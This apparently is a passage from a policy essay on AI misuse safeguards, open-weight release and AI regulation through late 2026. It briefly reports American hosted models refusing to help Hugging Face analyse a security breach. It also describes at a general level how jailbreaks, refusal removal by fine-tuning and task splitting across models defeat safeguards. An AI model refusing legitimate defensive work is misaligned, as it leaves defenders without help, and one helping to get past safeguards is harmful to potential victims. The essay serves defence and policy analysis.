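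A can't be sure that B will pay. With these payoffs, A should pay only if it thinks the chance that B will is better than two in three. A may easily believe that of one competitor. But if there are nine, each 95% likely to pay, the chance that all nine will is only 63%, so A should not pay. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a mathematical treatment of the same problem for computer systems, likewise finds that least-effort systems become less reliable as more people are involved.

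Varian also shows that the outcome depends on whoever gains least from reliability relative to the cost. If a high safety floor is worth only 3 to B, B loses 1 by paying for safeguards even when A pays, so B won't. A penalty of 2 for inadequate safeguards would make paying worthwhile for B. For least-effort goods, Varian recommends that courts set a level of due care and hold only those who fall short of it liable. Holding people liable for failures regardless of how careful they were doesn't generally produce the right amount of effort. With a known standard, each party also knows what to expect of the others.

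Coordination is easier if one party moves first and the other can see what it did. Once A has visibly added safeguards, an ordinary B gains 2 by doing the same and nothing by refusing. Public tests of safeguards are useful because they let each party see what the other has done, apart from any embarrassment they cause.

Companies could also agree on a minimum themselves. But AI companies worry that competition authorities would object if they cooperated, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), and Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what the law allows. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes that companies tell one another in advance how they would respond to particular events and how they would reach those decisions. They could say, for example, what each would do if a competitor released a dangerous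 open-weight model.

### How AI departs from the model

The least-effort column fits quite well when two models are equally capable and people can only switch between them. It fits other cases less well. A's safeguards still matter for tasks that B's model can't do, and when a task needs both models, the difficulty of getting past each one's safeguards adds up, as it would with total effort. A company may also have its own reasons to guard a model, such as avoiding lawsuits, that don't depend on its competitors.

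A developer that has published a model's weights can't add safeguards to the copies people have already downloaded. If that model can do a harmful task once someone has removed its refusals, rules for other developers will hardly make the task harder. Rules about models can mainly prevent new models from making it easier to do harmful tasks that published models can't yet do. For tasks that published models can already do, the better hope is to make the harm itself more difficult, for instance by fixing security flaws in software.

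### A minimum standard for hosted models

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is close to Varian's idea of due care. Timm and colleagues published it along with their prices for breaking four hosted models. Under the standard, developers should use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of a set of common jailbreaks reliably gets practical help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks. A model can meet the standard and still be insecure, but one that fails it lacks protection that competitors already have.

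The standard is achievable, at least for the attacks in the July test. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks in that test. Timm and colleagues say that the defences the other developers need are publicly described. They advise putting independent checks on the request, the model's reasoning and the answer, so that one check can catch what another misses.

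A developer wouldn't need an expert to find most of the gaps. In Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the random search found much the same gaps as the experienced tester, and their success rates correlated at 0.93 across the ten pairings of model and subject. This suggests that a cheap automatic search can show a company where to work first.

The standard covers only hosted models and fixed attacks, and publicity is the only pressure on companies to meet it. If xAI and Google met it, the minimum level of safety would rise for tasks that Grok or Gemini can do but unguarded open-weight models can't. The standard would do little about task splitting, which doesn't require a jailbreak.

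Different companies' safeguards are also hard to compare. For biology, the GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. A legal duty of care would need a measure of this kind, and FAR.AI's measure is a modest start.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of open weights

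An open-weight model's protection has to be in its weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model resists tampering if it never learned the dangerous material. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents on biology that could help with weapons.

An automatic search for suspicious terms flagged 8% to 9% of the documents. One version of the filter removed all of them. Another used a small AI model to recheck part of the data and put harmless documents back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

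The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary model on tests of the dangerous subjects and equally well on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. The filtering was substantially resistant to this, whereas people can typically undo protections added after training within a few hundred steps.

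These models were small even in 2025, and the ordinary one scored only 50% on the four-option biology test, where guessing would give 25%, so it had fairly little knowledge to lose. The fine-tuning also used only about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training's 550 billion, and a well-funded attacker could use more. The experiment is good evidence that restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing a refusal, but not that the same would be true for a model the size of GLM-5.3.

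A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. Another technique, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped, but none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. That attacker still has to get the information somewhere, possibly from a strong hosted model. Data filtering by one developer therefore makes another developer's safeguards more valuable, which is the opposite of what happens when people can switch to a less guarded model.

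Filtering training data is less promising for hacking, which relies on ordinary programming. According to Z.ai's description of *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its improvement came from later training. During that training, its hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. Removing documents about cyberattacks from the base model's training data probably wouldn't have prevented this, and it would have made the model less useful to people who defend software.

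### Delaying the release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while the company tested and strengthened its safeguards. The weights became available on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after that.

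The company also tried to help defenders. On the day of the announcement, it opened a website where it reported that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high-risk or critical. Some were in the Linux kernel, which runs much of the internet. The company also offered open-source maintainers a scan of their projects by a GLM model.

It isn't clear how many of those flaws had been repaired by 28 August. Even Firefox fixes took a median of 19 days to reach users, so a fix published on the first day of Z.ai's two-week delay would still not have reached many people by the last. The safeguards that Z.ai worked on during the delay proved easy to get past.

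The delay did give outsiders time to discuss the release before it became irreversible. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The article contrasts this warning with a joint US and UK test of an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3. In 41 attack tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models achieved it in 20 on average. The test supports caution about alarming predictions, but it is limited evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored much higher than Kimi K3 on the same set of tasks in Z.ai's own testing.

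A longer delay would help more if other developers observed it too. OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models in July 2025 for extra safety tests. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), by the same three researchers, proposes release tiers that would require stronger evidence of safety before developers published the weights of more capable models. The weights of some models might be available only to verified users.

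Verified users could still leak the weights, so this would be much less secure than keeping the model on the developer's computers. But it would allow research that a hosted service doesn't, and the developer could admit more users as defences improved.

### Duties for the sites that host modified models

A law could also require sites such as Hugging Face to act on models whose safeguards other people have removed. For example, the sites might have to take down models advertised for attacks, answer complaints within a set time, or check who uploads versions of the most capable models. Hugging Face already has its own rules, but its uneven treatment of modified GLM-5.3 models suggests that it doesn't apply them consistently.

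Checking every modified model would be a large job, so a platform could begin with versions of the most capable models. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 already lists versions that other people have made from it. At one point it showed three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones, few enough to check. Someone could try to avoid a check by not saying which model theirs came from, so the platform would also have to compare the models' weights.

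Such duties would mainly affect casual misusers. The same page recorded 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month, and anyone with the original weights can remove the refusals without using the site again. People could still share modified models on smaller sites or privately. A strict rule could also drive away researchers who study these models for good reasons.

Another possibility is to control the companies that run open-weight models for customers. GLM-5.3's licence does this in a small way. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a business that makes more than $10 billion a year, including its affiliates, must pass a security review by Z.ai before it lets others use or fine-tune the model. This rule covers the largest cloud companies but no one who runs the model privately, and criminals ignore licences. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that the Chinese military used Meta's models even though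 the licence forbade it.

### Preparing before the next model arrives

The capability lag gives defenders a few months' warning of what open-weight models will be able to do. Suppose the lag is five months, and defenders need one month to get access to the closed model and two to find and repair a flaw. Companies then have two months to install the repair, and one that takes three is a month late. Faster installation may help defenders more than a better flaw-finding model.

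Finding software flaws is what Hirshleifer calls a best-shot good, because one good search can protect everyone who uses the software. Hirshleifer expected people to underinvest most in such goods, since everyone can wait for somebody else to do the work. Governments therefore have a reason to pay for searches of widely used free software, whose maintainers often have little money. Installing the repairs is different, because each organisation has to do it for itself.

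In biology, defenders can concentrate on materials that an attacker can't do without. Özcan and colleagues recommend more rigorous screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A supplier that checks orders and customers' identities may stop an attacker who used any AI model, even one on a private computer, or no AI at all. But screening has its own least-effort problem, since a refused customer can try another supplier. The rule would have to cover all suppliers, preferably in more than one country.

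Özcan and colleagues also want AI safety institutes to exchange information with bodies that already deal with such threats. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, for instance, has a scientific board that assesses new technologies. Specialists like these could tell AI testers which steps of an attack are actually difficult, and the testers could tell them which steps models are making easier.

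### Laws and promises as of December 2026

Voluntary promises have had some effect. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish policies on severe risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve published policies, but companies can rewrite them.

The European Union's AI Act binds anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). A voluntary code of practice gives detailed guidance on how to comply. Its safety chapter sets out duties for models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). The code also covers open-weight models. Because developers can't easily monitor these models after release, it emphasises safeguards before release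 and clear information for people who build on them.

In June 2026, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Those duties concern uses such as education and the courts, so the delay has little effect on the misuse of general-purpose models. A more relevant criticism, from Gardhouse and colleagues, is that the Act attaches duties to separate models and systems, so it works poorly when harm involves several companies and none of them has complete information.

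California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. It doesn't exempt open-weight models or foreign companies, but the revenue threshold leaves out many smaller developers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is broadly similar and was due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws rely mostly on disclosure, and neither sets minimum safeguards for every model.

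Congress may go further. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals, none of them law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which would be most useful for open weights because nobody can recall them. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which is a different problem from deliberate misuse by a person. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. An American regulator would have little power over a developer that publishes weights from Beijing.

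The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, is voluntary. Six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, September 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Several of the six publish open-weight models, so the standards could affect open-weight releases as well as hosted services.

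In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. But the agreement has no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign it, according to The Next Web's article that month, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

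In a report on 20 November, two House committee chairs called for barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and for building up American open models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November). This might protect the government from flaws hidden in a Chinese model, but it would do almost nothing about misuse, because criminals could still download models such as GLM-5.3.

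China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that the rules focused on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and dealt less with the dangers of very capable models.

| Rule or promise | Open-weight models | Foreign developers | Several models used together |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Covered, mainly before release | Covered if the model is on the EU market | Duties attach to separate models and systems |
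| California's law | Covered | Covered above the revenue limit | Covered only if the developer's model contributed materially to the harm |
| White House Accord | Some signatories publish them | No foreign signatories | Concerns each company's internal controls |
| Paris Call | Some signatories publish them | Signatories only | Shared alerts might help |
| House chairs' proposal | Chinese ones only | Aimed at them | No effect on misuse |
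| China's 2023 rules | Covered | Covered if they offer services to the public in China | Not a main concern |

The rules are weakest in the last column. California's test would probably cover a model that did the hard part of a divided attack, if investigators could show that it did. But no rule in the table clearly requires a developer to test its model together with another company's before release.

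### Should governments restrict open weights?

The main argument for restricting open weights is that publishing them can't be undone. A government that wrongly blocks a release can allow it later, but it can't recall the copies of a model it should have blocked. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, warns that people might discover a dangerous ability only after criminals have used it, and that the lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't prove safety. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it.

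Open-weight models also bring benefits that are hard to get any other way. Researchers can examine and change them, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their filtering experiment. They have published the models from that experiment for others to study. Start-ups, schools and governments can adapt open-weight models without depending on one of a few large companies. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software in general will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, though they admit there are few studies of open-weight AI itself.

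Some qualities that make these models dangerous also make them useful. GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run as the leading American models and did about as well in two outside tests of cybersecurity skills, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). A low price helps criminals as well as small companies that can't afford a security team.

The best example of a benefit for defence is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the break-in of July 2026, after American models had refused to help. The company had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. GLM-5.2, running on the company's own computers, helped it analyse the record in hours, when this would usually have taken days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). None of the attackers' data, including the passwords and keys in it, left the company.

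Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it isn't neutral, but it says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises that, before an attack happens, defenders choose and check a capable model they can run themselves. Vetted access to a less restricted hosted model might also have solved the problem of refusals if the company had obtained it beforehand, but it wouldn't have kept the stolen passwords in-house.

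The incident also shows why a ban on Chinese models could cause problems for American defenders. The House chairs' plan to build up American open models would help, but only if those models were good at analysing attacks.

A restriction in one country would have limited effect while developers elsewhere published equally capable models. If the United States restricted its open models, American researchers and companies would lose them, and misusers would download Chinese ones instead. The case for a restriction is strongest when a model is well ahead of everything already published, because misusers have no unguarded model that can do the same tasks. Even a temporary restriction would give defenders time to prepare. Once an equally capable model is freely available, the restriction prevents much less misuse, and a government should be willing to lift it.
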